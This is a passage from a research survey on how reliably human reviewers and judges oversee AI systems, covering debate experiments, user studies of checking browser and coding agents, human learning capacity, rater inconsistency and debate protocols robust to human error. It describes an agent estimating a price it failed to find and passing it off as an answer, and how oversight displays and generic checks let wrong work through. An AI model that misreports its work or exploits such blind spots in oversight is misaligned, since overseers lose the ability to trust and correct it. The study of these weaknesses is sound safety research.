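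The experiment covered 49 arguments and 2,722 judgments. Judges who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. With the full two-level arguments, the method accepted 10 of 24 true claims and 1 of 25 false ones. But the researchers chose the rules for combining judgments after seeing the data, and the result depended heavily on them. Under another reasonable setting, only 60% of the accepted claims were true. Judges disagreed widely about individual steps. With one-level arguments, the method accepted 9 true claims and 2 false ones, and the experiment could not show that two levels worked better.

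As in the product rule for true claims, every extra step gave a true claim another chance to be rejected. The judges were only partly to blame, since mistakes by the experts who built the arguments contributed to 8 of the 12 rejections of true claims that Ought examined. In Zhang, Foster and Sedoc's terms, those mistakes are a low *a* rather than a low *c*.

A harder problem is that a judge could carry out the step perfectly and still pass a false claim. One of the false claims that got through was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotes called the activists "rich kids" and "brats". Other parts of the review suggested that they were older, but that evidence was scattered, and no short quote could convey it. Small checks are useful only if a false claim must fail at least some of them. The list of requirements guarantees this for the schedule, but nothing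 does for a film review.

Splitting up the work may still make people less dependent on the model being right. In an experiment from *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who saw a model's top two answers gained 17 percentage points in accuracy on questions the model had answered correctly, but did not improve significantly on those it had got wrong. People who answered smaller sub-questions without seeing the model's answers did not show this imbalance.

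### People reviewing an agent's work

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking an AI agent that operates a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

In the first study, participants supervised several tasks at once, with a full record of the agent's actions and screenshots. Together, they and the agent got wrong 1 of 9 pizza orders, 5 of 10 recipe searches, and 10 of 12 price comparisons for aquarium passes. The agent often failed to find the youth price and estimated it instead. Half of the participants whose agent did this noticed, and none of them ended up with the right answer.

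The second study tested three ways of summarising a finished task. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a short text linked its statements to screenshots, and a specification listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions.

| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 s |
| Linked text | 52% | 83% | 390 s |
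| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 s |

The tasks differed between summaries, so the comparison is only suggestive. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable.

In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the specification into the agent's full record and compared this with the ordinary display. Twelve new participants each judged four answers per display, two right and two wrong, with about five minutes per answer. Accuracy was 73% with the ordinary display and 77% with the new one, a difference of two answers out of 48. People who correctly identified an error took 271 seconds with the ordinary display and 230 with the new one. But those who accepted a wrong answer were more confident with the new display (4.8 against 3.6 on a seven-point scale).

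The reported averages also imply that participants missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. The whole gain in accuracy came from two right answers that people had rejected under the ordinary display. The new display may not have helped people catch wrong answers because it put a green tick next to a requirement whenever the agent's record showed it as completed, even if that record was wrong. In the schedule example, by contrast, the organiser compares the model's answers with original records that the model cannot alter.

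These mistakes lead to acceptance far more often than rejection, so the assumption in the formula for q̄ that botched checks pass is fairly realistic. The guarantee for true claims is probably too pessimistic, because it covers the case where every botched check causes a rejection, while someone who skims a correct answer usually accepts it.

Programmers make a different kind of error when they properly carry out a check that cannot reveal the fault. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed Python tasks with a coding agent whose code was correct, visibly broken, or wrong in a way that the automatic checks did not detect. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident, in many cases after running generic checks. When a check cannot reveal the fault, q is 1, so passing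 it adds no evidence.

One of the 12 regular AI users interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues said they checked a system's work at first but stopped once it seemed to be doing well. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc's bound on c has to hold after any history, including a long run of good answers.

This is why detection rates from such studies cannot simply go into the formula. In the third study of the browser agent, people accepted 46% of wrong answers. If that were a valid q̄ for each new reviewer, the chance of four reviewers in a row accepting a wrong answer would be about 4%. But an average over different errors hides the ones that nearly everyone misses. In the first study, only two of the twelve participants noticed that the agent had assumed they lived outside Washington State, which affects the price of an aquarium ticket. Four people chosen at random from those twelve would all miss it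 42% of the time.

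## People as learners of limited capacity

Without a checklist, a reviewer reading patient files first has to form an idea of what the predictor gets wrong. They may notice that several patients with favourable estimates died, look for what those patients have in common, and settle on smoking. In the third model of the human checker, the class of tests consists of all the patterns a person could come up with this way.

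The model limits the variety of patterns a reviewer can think of, which learning theorists call capacity. It doesn't limit the size of the reviewer's brain or the number of files they read. Reviewers miss any fault that doesn't fit a pattern they can think of, so those with more capacity can find more real faults, but they will also see more patterns that are there by chance.

### Fitting random labels

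Suppose someone labels ten files A or B by tossing a coin. A rule chosen beforehand, such as "smokers are A and everyone else is B", has about a 5% chance of matching at least eight of the labels. A person who can try 20 unrelated rules has about a two in three chance of finding at least one that does this well. That rule would look convincing but would predict the next file's label no better than guessing.

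*Rademacher complexity* measures capacity by how well the best available rule fits random labels. Let F be a set of rules, each of which gives every case x a value f(x) of +1 or −1. Draw n cases at random, toss a coin to give each one a label σᵢ of +1 or −1, and find the rule that fits best. The complexity is the average score of that rule over many repetitions:

R = E [ max over f in F of | (2/n) Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ) | ]

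A rule scores 2 if it matches every label and 0 if it matches half of them. It also scores 2 if it gets every label wrong, because reversing it would get them all right. Even a set with a single rule averages 0.75 with five cases and 0.25 with 40, because coin tosses rarely split evenly.

Capacity determines how far anyone can trust a good fit. According to a theorem by Peter Bartlett and Shahar Mendelson, with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in F satisfies

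error on new cases ≤ error on the n cases seen + R/2 + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

Limited capacity matters to the builder of a predictor as well as to the reviewer. Any rule for guessing outcomes can be used as a test that accepts a file when the guess matches the outcome. The builder has to estimate from a sample how often each test accepts real files. If the class of rules is rich and the sample is small, some tests will accept an unusually high share of the sample by chance, and the builder will correct faults that do not exist.

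### How many files a guarantee needs

The bound that Dwork and colleagues gave grows with the logarithm of the number of tests, so it gives no guarantee for an infinite class. One such class contains the rule "patients younger than a survive and the rest die" for every possible age a. These rules are too similar to fit much noise. Given two patients of different ages, no rule in the class predicts that the younger one dies and the older one survives.

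Hu, Peale and Reingold (2022), in *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability*, replace the number of tests with a dimension that captures this. For tests built from yes-or-no rules, it is the VC dimension, the largest number of patients for whom the rules can produce every possible combination of guesses. The age rules have dimension 1. For tests that respond by degrees, the paper uses a more general version, the fat-shattering dimension. At a tolerance of 0.05, a builder who knows nothing in advance about the true probabilities needs at least about one file for every eight units of dimension. A number of files proportional to the dimension is also enough, but the multiplier grows roughly as 1/ε⁴, where ε is the tolerance.

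If the builder does know something in advance, the dimension alone no longer determines how much data the builder needs. Suppose the builder knows that half the patients have a disease that nobody survives. Tests that cover only those patients require no data, because the builder can predict 0 for all of them. An equally rich set of tests that covers only the other half may require a lot of data.

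The amount of data an auditor needs also depends on Rademacher complexity. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto, 2026) considers an auditor who must decide whether files come from a known distribution or from one that some test in a class can tell apart from it. If the class fits random labels on m files poorly enough, compared with ε, then m files plus on the order of 1/ε² more are enough. If it fits them well, the auditor needs at least about √m files. The lower bound comes from splitting m files into two random halves. A class that fits random labels well will contain a test that separates the halves by chance, so it can distinguish a source that supplies files from only one half from the original source. But the auditor can't detect the difference until a file comes up twice, which takes about √m draws.

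Human patterns pose a further problem because nobody can list them. A developer could at best show people labelled cases and ask which rule fits. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) analyses a developer in this position who has software that returns the best-fitting rule. The goal is multicalibration, which requires that, within every group in a class, each predicted value match the average outcome of the cases that receive it.

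For a class of dimension d, this builder needs about d/ε³ files, while a builder who can list the class needs only about 1/ε³ + d/ε². With d = 100 and ε = 0.05, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 800,000 files against 48,000. The builder also has to ask the software on the order of d/ε⁶ questions, or about six billion, which is too many for people to answer in its place. Okoroafor shows that for some classes, an auditor needs more computation to work out how far a given predictor is from being multicalibrated than the builder needs to learn a multicalibrated one.

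### An experiment with shapes and words

None of these results gives the capacity of an actual person. Zhu, Rogers and Gibson (2009), in *Human Rademacher Complexity*, measured it by asking people to learn random labels. They preferred this to the VC dimension because showing that people can label ten items in every possible way would take 1,024 labellings, and showing that ten is the maximum would mean showing that people can't do the same for any set of eleven.

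The participants were 80 undergraduates in eight groups of ten. Half of the groups saw computer-generated shapes that ranged from spiky to smooth, and half saw English words with strong emotional associations, such as "funeral" and "joy". Each participant had three minutes to study a sheet of 5, 10, 20 or 40 items, each randomly labelled A or B. They then did ten sums to clear their short-term memory, received the same items in a new order, and labelled them. Nobody told them that the original labels were random or that the items were the same.

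Zhu and colleagues plot most of the results without printing the numbers, but the values for 5 and 40 items follow from the error bounds they report:

| Items studied | Shapes | Words | A single fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.76 | 0.75 |
| 40 | 0.29 | 0.67 | 0.25 |

With five items, participants could fit almost any labels. In interviews, nine out of ten in each domain explained the labels with a rule. One thought the category depended on whether a shape "faces" downward, and another on whether a word contained the letter T. A third made up a story in which a queen sat in a meadow before someone threw a grenade (B for "before") and bodies and skulls followed (A for "after"). With 40 items, about half of the participants said the labels were random. The score for shapes was then barely higher than the score from using one fixed rule or guessing.

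A follow-up with 40 more students used real categories. These sorted shapes by smoothness, with either one cut-off or two, and words by emotional tone or length. After studying 5 or 40 labelled items, each student classified those items and 100 others. Zhu and colleagues compared the errors with Bartlett and Mendelson's bound at δ = 0.05. For a student who made no mistakes on the 40 items they had studied, the bound on the error rate for other items was 0.34 for shapes and 0.53 for words.

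All 40 students stayed within their bounds, though the theorem would have allowed about two exceptions. But this was an easy test to pass, because a student who guesses will be wrong half the time and only nine students had a bound below 50%. Those nine, who had all studied 40 shapes, got between 1% and 16% of the other items wrong.

The clearest sign of overfitting came from the five students who learned the word-length category from five examples. They all labelled their examples correctly but then mislabelled an average of 51% of the other words. One thought the category was "things you can go inside". On average, the gap between the error rates on the examples and on the other words was larger where the measured capacity was higher. *Capacity, Learning, Teaching* (Zhu, 2013) notes that the theory does not predict this, since it only gives an upper bound on the gap.

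### No single capacity

With 10, 20 and 40 items, capacity was significantly higher for words than for shapes. Participants knew much more about the words, and Zhu and colleagues suggest that this knowledge gave them more ways to explain the labels. If so, a person's capacity depends on the material, and a developer could not measure it once and use the result everywhere. A radiologist, for example, may see dozens of possible patterns in a set of scans and hardly any in a table of billing codes.

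To support the claim that reviewers will find no fault, the developer would therefore have to measure capacity with the same kind of reviewer and file that the claim covers. That guarantee needs more data when the reviewers are experts, because they have a richer class of tests. Expertise also makes a reviewer who has read only five files more likely to report a fault that isn't there, unless they test the idea on new files.

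People's measured capacity still implies a need for far fewer labelled cases than the capacity of circuits does. Suppose the score for words keeps falling in proportion to 1/√n, as it roughly did between 5 and 40 items. By Bartlett and Mendelson's bound, about 110,000 labelled cases would then be enough to ensure, with 95% confidence, that no rule's true error exceeds its sample error by more than one percentage point. The class of all circuits with 10¹⁵ gates needed about 5 × 10²⁰ cases at the same tolerance. However, the smaller number covers only the rules that students could find in three minutes, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that study time, instructions and motivation probably affect capacity too.

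It is also unclear how much of the difference between words and shapes came from memory. Zhu and colleagues argue that memory cannot explain it, because participants had equally many items to remember in both domains, but lists of the same length can differ in how hard they are to memorise. The Psychonomic Society's *Visual long-term memory is massive, but only if the memories are meaningful* describes an experiment in which people studied more than 200 scrambled pictures of objects and recognised them only slightly more often than chance, while they remembered meaningful pictures much better. Zhu and colleagues also argue that it may not matter whether participants memorised the labels or learned a rule, since their measure treats the person as a black box that produces labels. It does matter for a reviewer, because someone who has only memorised past outcomes cannot use them to judge the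 next patient.

### One shared class, used perfectly

To calculate capacity from the participants' answers, Zhu and colleagues assume that everyone can use the same set of rules. They also assume that each participant uses the rule that fits best, because the formula depends on the best fit in the whole set and the experiment reveals only one rule per person.

Their follow-up suggests that at least one of these assumptions is false. Of the five students who learned emotional tone from 40 words, three labelled all of their examples correctly and made errors on at most 5% of the others. The remaining two got 70% and 62% of their examples wrong. If everyone has the same rules, these two had the rule that worked for their classmates, so they did not use their best rule. They may have had it but mixed up A and B, since reversing their answers would have cut their errors to 30% and 38%.

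Both assumptions can make the measured capacity too low. A participant who overlooks their best rule scores lower than they could have. And if people have different rules, a medical board of ten can draw on more patterns than its average member. Underestimates are dangerous for anyone trying to prove that the board will find no fault. Guessing can make the measured capacity too high, as the shape scores with 40 items show.

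The sample was also small. Even if both assumptions held, the theorem Zhu and colleagues use guarantees with 95% confidence only that an estimate from ten people with 40 items each will be within about 0.27 of the true value. Reducing that margin to 0.05 would take about 300 people.

No later study through 2026 appears to have repeated the measurement in people. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) applies the idea to neural networks, where finding the best fit exactly is also infeasible. The nearest recent figures for people come from *Comparing supervised learning dynamics* (2024), in which participants learned to classify images over six rounds. By the end, they correctly classified about 79% of the training images and 75% of new ones. That gap shows how much they overfitted on one real task, but it does not measure their capacity, because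 people who could fit almost any labels may still learn the correct rule when there is one.

*Do additional features help or hurt category learning?* bears more directly on whether a reviewer will catch a fault. It tested how people learn categories from items with many features. Extra features made no difference when the categories depended on overall resemblance, but extra irrelevant ones made people do worse when the categories depended on a single feature. A model with limited computing capacity matched people's performance best in almost all conditions. If the same effect holds for patient files, a predictor that goes wrong only for smokers will be harder to catch the more each file contains.

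## Inconsistent answers and a class with blurred edges

Modelling a reviewer as one test in a class assumes that they consistently apply a single rule. Real reviewers contradict themselves, and few follow any simple rule exactly. This mismatch matters little in a proof that reviewers will find no fault, but it matters much more to someone who relies on reviewers to catch faults.

### The same question twice

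*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports some extreme contradictions in two public collections of ratings of chatbot replies and harmful prompts. One person scored the same exchange, in which a chatbot answers "Hello" with a greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Another rated a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 out of 100 for harm, and a reworded version at 0. Across three pairs of prompts with the same meaning, the same person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases.

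Studies that simply repeat a question find milder inconsistency. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people chose between two chatbot replies to their own queries, then judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same reply in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), eight people rated the similarity of two AI responses on a five-point scale. When they saw a pair again at least a dozen items later, with the two responses swapped, they gave the same overall rating in 16 of 24 cases and never moved by more than one point. The annotators in *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) repeated their earlier answers 82% of the time, but only five questions were repeated.

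These samples are small, but in all of them people often changed their answers. Replacing people with AI judges does not remove the problem. The most consistent model that *Rating Roulette* (2025) tested on a set of chatbot conversations gave the same verdict on all three runs in only 61.3% of cases.

### Choosing a test at random

Suppose a reviewer is strict on some days and lenient on others. For each file they use test A₁ with probability w₁, test A₂ with probability w₂, and so on. All of these tests are in the class, and the probabilities don't depend on the file or on whether its outcome is real. Let aⱼ be the rate at which Aⱼ accepts real files, and bⱼ the rate at which it accepts simulated ones. The reviewer then accepts Σ wⱼaⱼ of the real files and Σ wⱼbⱼ of the simulated ones, so their advantage is

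| Σ wⱼ(aⱼ − bⱼ) | ≤ Σ wⱼ | aⱼ − bⱼ | ≤ Σ wⱼε = ε

The last step works because the probabilities add up to 1. A reviewer who switches between tests at random therefore has no more advantage than the best single test in the class.

Switching between tests can even make the reviewer weaker. The correction loop described earlier ended with a predictor that gives patients under 60 a survival chance of 0.715 and the rest 0.571. Against this predictor, the test "survived" accepts real files about 4 percentage points less often than simulated ones, while "survived and is under 60" accepts them about 4 points more often. If a reviewer tosses a coin to decide which test to use, the two gaps nearly cancel, leaving the reviewer with almost no advantage.

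The same bound applies to a hospital that sends each file to a randomly chosen member of a board. The members can disagree to any extent, as long as each member's test is in the class.

However, the choice of test must not depend on the file. Suppose a reviewer rejects every patient under 60 without reading further and applies the test "survived" to everyone else. Rejecting everyone has an advantage of 0, and "survived" has an advantage of about 0.04. But combining them this way gives the test "survived and is 60 or over", which is not in the class and has an advantage of 0.086 against the same predictor. Fatigue can cause the same problem. A reviewer who becomes careless in the afternoon still satisfies the bound if the files arrive in random order, but may not if the oldest patients always come last.

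### Tests that nearly match the class

A reviewer may also apply a rule that is close to the class but not in it. Let h be the probability that the person accepts a given file, and let A be the probability that some test in the class, or some random choice among such tests, accepts it. Suppose that the gap between h and A is at most δ on average over real files, and also at most δ on average over simulated ones. Write H and A for the two overall acceptance rates. Then

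| H(real) − H(sim) | ≤ | H(real) − A(real) | + | A(real) − A(sim) | + | A(sim) − H(sim) | ≤ δ + ε + δ

The first and last terms are each at most δ because an average can't shift by more than the average gap. The middle term is the test's advantage, which Dwork and colleagues' definition limits to ε. The person's advantage is therefore at most ε + 2δ. With ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.12.

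So a reviewer who departs from the class on one file in 20 can raise the limit sixfold. The full 2δ arises only if the reviewer departs in opposite directions, accepting extra real files and rejecting extra simulated ones. Being equally lenient with both kinds does not make a reviewer better at telling them apart. But a proof cannot rely on equal leniency, because a reviewer who has noticed a genuine fault departs from the class in these opposite directions.

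*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) derives a bound of the same form for a different system. Several overseers score each action an AI agent could take, and the agent incurs a penalty for actions whose scores differ from those of a safe default. If the overseers' errors on any action add up to at most σ, the penalty is wrong by at most 2σ, because both sets of scores being compared may contain errors.

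### Estimating δ

A developer could estimate δ by collecting people's verdicts on a set of files, fitting a test from the class to some of them, and counting disagreements on the rest. If the fitted test disagreed with the human verdict on 50 of the 1,000 remaining files, the estimate would be 0.05, give or take about 0.014. The developer needs one estimate from files with real outcomes and another from files with simulated outcomes.

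Measuring δ only on real files, which hospitals already have, can miss a doctor's ability to tell real files from simulated ones. Suppose a fifth of patients have a disease that nobody survives, and the other patients survive at a rate of 0.7. The predictor gives the first group a 0.5 chance of survival and the second group 0.575. Overall survival is then 56% in both the real and the simulated files, so the test "survived" has no advantage. A doctor applies the same test but also rejects any file in which someone survived the fatal disease. No real file shows this, so she agrees with the test on every real file, and a study of real files alone would put δ at 0. But 10% of simulated files do show it, so she accepts 56% of real files and 46% of simulated ones, an advantage of 0.10.

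The simulated files also change whenever the developer changes the predictor. An estimate of δ from one version may not hold for the next, even if the reviewers' habits stay the same.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* suggests how large δ could be, although it concerns preferences between chatbot replies. Its model scores each pair of replies on 12 features, such as whether one makes unwarranted assumptions about the user, and weighs them to predict which reply a person will choose. Among pairs where people had called one reply much better, it correctly predicted 72.8% of the choices made by people it had not been fitted to. If the remaining 27% were δ, the limit at ε = 0.02 would be about 0.56, which is too weak to be very useful.

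That figure is probably too pessimistic, because some of the model's misses come from people's own inconsistency. When participants had strongly preferred a reply, they preferred it again 74% of the time. If, as a simplification, they gave their more likely answer with the same probability on every question, and independently each time, that probability would be about 0.85, since 0.85² + 0.15² is about 0.74. Even a model that always predicted the more likely answer would then miss about 15% of individual choices.

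Those misses need not count towards δ. Someone who follows a test but reverses its verdict 15% of the time is choosing at random between the test and its opposite, which has the same advantage. On these assumptions, random reversals account for 15 of the 27 points, which leaves about 0.12 for δ and lowers the limit to 0.26. The calculation is rough, partly because it rests on 46 repeated comparisons and participants could also answer "about the same". A proper estimate would require asking each person the same questions several times, because one answer per question can't show whether a person is wavering or following an unfamiliar rule.

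### Random and systematic error

The bounds so far help to show that reviewers will find no fault. Inconsistency is a bigger problem when someone relies on reviewers to catch a fault. If only one reviewer in five splits the patients by age, and the others use tests with no advantage, a randomly chosen reviewer has a fifth of the age test's advantage. The number of files needed to notice a difference grows with the inverse square of the advantage, so the hospital would need about 25 times as many files.

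The usual remedy is to ask several people and take the majority answer. Suppose each of five judges is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent. The majority is right if at least three of them are, which has probability

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.94

Now suppose that the five share a misconception and so all get the same 20% of questions wrong. They always vote unanimously, and the majority is still right only 80% of the time. A hundred judges with the same misconception would do no better. Majority voting corrects random errors, which vary independently each time someone asks the question, but not systematic errors, which recur every time.

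Overman and Bayati's system becomes more cautious after each harmful action and less cautious after each safe one, which keeps the rate of harm near a chosen target. Random feedback errors that average zero raise the guaranteed limit on that rate by less and less as the system takes more actions. With errors of typical size 0.1, the increase is below 0.025 after 100 actions and below 0.0025 after 10,000, with 95% confidence. If errors of up to 0.1 can all be in the same direction, the limit stays 0.1 higher however long the system runs.

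*Cognitive Science*, part of a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists limited attention, cognitive biases and moral blind spots among the sources of systematic error. Expert judgment can also be unreliable. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of nineteenth-century physicists, who widely believed that light waves travelled through an invisible medium called the aether. Because so many of them shared this belief, polling more physicists would not have corrected it.

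Inconsistent raters may still lean in one direction. Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower, on average, than the more consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of the gap in scores may be an artefact of the scale, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to contradict themselves. But the findings suggest that a panel's verdict can depend on how many inconsistent raters it includes.

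Most panels fall somewhere between independent errors and identical ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for nine AI models from seven families. The models had to say whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. The average correlation φ between two models' errors was 0.391. A formula from survey sampling converts k correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones:

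k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

The panel of nine models was right 72% of the time, about the same as its best member. If the models' votes had been independent, the panel would have been right about 94% of the time. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. At this correlation (φ), no number of extra judges could make the panel equivalent to more than 1/φ, or about 2.6, independent votes.

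People seem to do better. Kohli estimates that ten people answering such questions count as between 4.0 and 5.8 independent voters. By the same formula, the correlation between two people's errors is roughly 0.08 to 0.16, and an unlimited number of people would count as only about 6 to 12 independent voters. But this estimate treats people as interchangeable, and the "correct" answer to each question is whatever most of 100 people chose. A misconception shared by most people is counted as correct, so the data don't show the errors that majority voting is least able to fix.

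### What agreement between raters measures

Agreement between people who check AI outputs varies greatly with the question they are asked. In *MKA* (2026), human raters checked AI agents' professional work against narrow pass-or-fail criteria. In *GDPval* (2025), experts from the relevant occupation spent over an hour on each comparison of work by people and AI models. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists rated individual comments from human and AI peer reviews of published papers.

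| Study | Question | Agreement between raters |
|---|---|---|
| *MKA* | Does the work meet this criterion? | 99.8% |
| *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* | Is this comment correct? | 85.8% |
| *GDPval* | Which piece of work is better? | 71% |
| *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* | How significant is this comment? (three levels) | 59.9% |

Overall verdicts on a large piece of work can be even less stable. In *BankerToolBench* (2026), 21 investment bankers rated documents that AI models had prepared. When one banker gave one of the better ratings, a second banker agreed well under half the time.

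Raw percentages can also overstate how consistent the raters were. The scientists judged most comments to be correct, so two of them would often have agreed even if neither had read the comment. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.28 for correctness. This implies that chance alone would have produced about 80% agreement, compared with the 85.8% observed.

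Answers can also be inconsistent because individual people waver or because different people steadily disagree. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, a person's second rating of overall similarity was always within one point of their first, while two different people's ratings were that close only 78% of the time. Much of the disagreement therefore came from stable differences between raters, and asking the same rater again would not have removed it.

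High agreement is not evidence of accuracy either. Two judges who are each right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question, with independent errors, agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Two judges who are equally accurate but share all their errors always agree. The first pair agrees less often, but a majority vote among many such judges would approach perfect accuracy, while a vote among many judges of the second kind would stay at 80%. A figure like 99.8% shows that there is very little random error, but measuring the systematic error requires knowing the right answers.

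### Letting one debater overrule the human

Formal analyses of debate between AI systems have mostly avoided this problem because, as Zhang, Foster and Sedoc point out, they treat human judgments as defining what is correct. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, instead allows some of those judgments to be wrong.

Irving starts with a long computation that sometimes asks a person a question and would give a safe answer if run in full. That would take too many resources, so a debate replaces it. Irving models the person as a map H: X → ΔY, which takes each question in X to a probability distribution over the possible answers in Y. If H usually answers a question correctly, the computation can ask it several times and take the majority answer. If H usually answers wrongly, repeating the question only makes the wrong answer look more certain, so the computation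 has to reach its conclusion through other questions.

Irving assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from some distribution μ, and that nobody knows which ones. (This ε is unrelated to the tolerance in outcome indistinguishability.) Alice argues that a claim is true, and Bob argues that it is false. Bob chooses a set of questions that makes up at most ε of μ, and whenever the debate reaches one of them, he may replace the human's answer with any other.

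Suppose ε is 1% and Alice has several separate arguments for a claim, each of which depends on one human answer. If each question makes up 0.4% of μ, Bob can overrule two answers but not three, so Alice wins with three arguments and loses with two. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives errors in any set of questions making up to 1% of μ. The conclusion is then safe wherever the human's mistakes are. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) calls this property robustness when the computation itself has it.

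Bob can't write out the whole set, because there are too many possible questions, so Irving adapts cross-examination. The protocol saves a copy of Bob at the start, called Cliff, and asks Cliff whether each question belongs to the set. It resets Cliff after every question so that earlier ones can't influence the answer, and it samples questions from μ to check that Cliff does not place too many of them in the set. Cliff must have worked out in advance which answers to reject anywhere in the debate, which Irving says could be very hard. Debaters with limited computing power would also cover only sets of errors with a short enough description.

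### Which questions the fraction refers to

Irving leaves open a difficulty with the choice of μ. It could be the distribution of questions that people normally receive or the distribution of questions that trained debaters ask them, and these may be very different. Suppose doctors are wrong on 1% of the medical questions they normally get, all of them about one rare drug interaction. Debaters trained to win might make that interaction the subject of half their questions. The doctors would then get half of the debaters' questions wrong.

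Neither choice of μ solves this. If Bob may overrule the answers to 1% of ordinary questions, that 1% can include every question about the interaction, so he can change half of the answers in the debate and Alice will struggle to establish even true claims. If Bob may overrule the answers to 1% of the questions that the debaters ask, most of the doctors' errors remain. In general, if debaters ask no question more than r times as often as people normally would, the error rate can grow by at most a factor of r, but in this example r is 50.

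A developer can observe which questions trained debaters ask, but may not know the ordinary distribution of questions. In both cases, the developer still has to assume that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of the questions. The doctor who rejected impossible survivors posed a similar problem, since her verdicts on real files did not show how she would treat simulated ones.

### Whether anyone can measure it

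Irving wants assumptions about people that experiments can verify. In a comment on the post, Wei Dai objects that ε does not meet this standard, because many of the questions in a debate have no known right answers to compare with people's answers.

Irving replies with two suggestions. The first is to put more effort into a sample of questions, for instance by giving them to larger teams with more expertise and time, and to see how often their answers differ from the ordinary ones. This also requires knowing μ, which Irving concedes is hard. It would reveal mistakes due to haste or ignorance, but not a misconception that the experts share, such as the past belief in the aether. The second suggestion, which Irving admits "isn't amazing", is to raise ε until the debates stop making progress on the task, then lower it slightly. This finds the largest error rate at which the protocol is still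 useful, but people's true error rate may be higher.

Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, thinks any account of human error needs to be much more complex, because people make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or manipulated, and manipulation can push their mistakes in a predictable direction.

Wei Dai also asks which claims could survive Bob's objections. He imagines replacing the human with an oracle that can tell whether any computer program will eventually stop. Alice wants to show that one particular program stops, but cannot prove it herself. That program and its close relatives are a tiny fraction of all programs, so Bob can overrule every answer the oracle gives about them. Similarly, questions about a single new drug could make up far less than 1% of all medical questions. Bob could then reject every human judgment about the drug, and Alice could not show that it was safe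 even if all those judgments were correct. Irving's reply does not address this objection.

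## Checkers who know things the predictor does not

Reviewers, like the doctor who saw that a patient could barely walk, can also fall outside a class of tests because they know something about the case that the predictor was never given. A larger circuit or more advice cannot make up for the missing fact.

### A fact missing from the file

Suppose a group of patients have identical records. In conversation, a doctor learns whether each patient has a property z, such as having someone at home who makes sure they take their medicine. Half of them do. Patients with z survive at a rate of 0.9 and those without it at a rate of 0.1. The overall survival rate is 0.5, and the predictor gives each patient a 0.5 chance of survival.

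A test on the records has an advantage of exactly 0, however much computing power it has. Because the records are identical, it can depend only on the outcome, and half the patients survive in both the real and the simulated files. The doctor can test whether the outcome matches z, accepting a file if a patient with z survived or a patient without z died. This test accepts 90% of real files but only 50% of simulated ones, because simulated outcomes do not depend on z. The doctor's advantage is therefore 0.4.

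Here, 0.5 is the correct probability given the records. Dwork and colleagues give a similar example of a predictor that was wrong about everyone, but in their example an unlimited computer could have worked out who would survive.

Adding the doctor's test to the class doesn't help either. The correction loop would have to raise the predictions for patients with z and lower them for the rest, but the records don't distinguish the two groups. If the predictor gives everyone the same probability p, simulated outcomes match z at a rate of 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is 0.5 whatever p is. The doctor's test therefore has an advantage of 0.4 against every predictor that uses only the records.

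Even if the doctor judges z correctly only 75% of the time, she has an advantage of 0.2.

Knowledge that the predictor lacks could help the doctor catch faults, so people who rely on her to do that would like her to have it, but anyone trying to prove that she will find no fault has to rule it out. Both need a way to find out whether she has it.

### Testing whether experts add information

An expert can know something useful and still make worse predictions overall than an algorithm, so comparing their accuracy does not show whether the doctor knows something the algorithm does not. In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) instead test the hypothesis that, among cases with the same recorded inputs X, the outcome Y is independent of the expert's judgment Ŷ. If so, the judgment does not help anyone who already has X to predict Y.

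Their test pairs up patients with identical inputs. Within each pair, it swaps the expert's two decisions with probability one half. It repeats the swapping many times and counts how often the shuffled decisions turn out at least as well as the real ones. If they rarely do, the expert can tell apart patients whom no algorithm could distinguish using those inputs.

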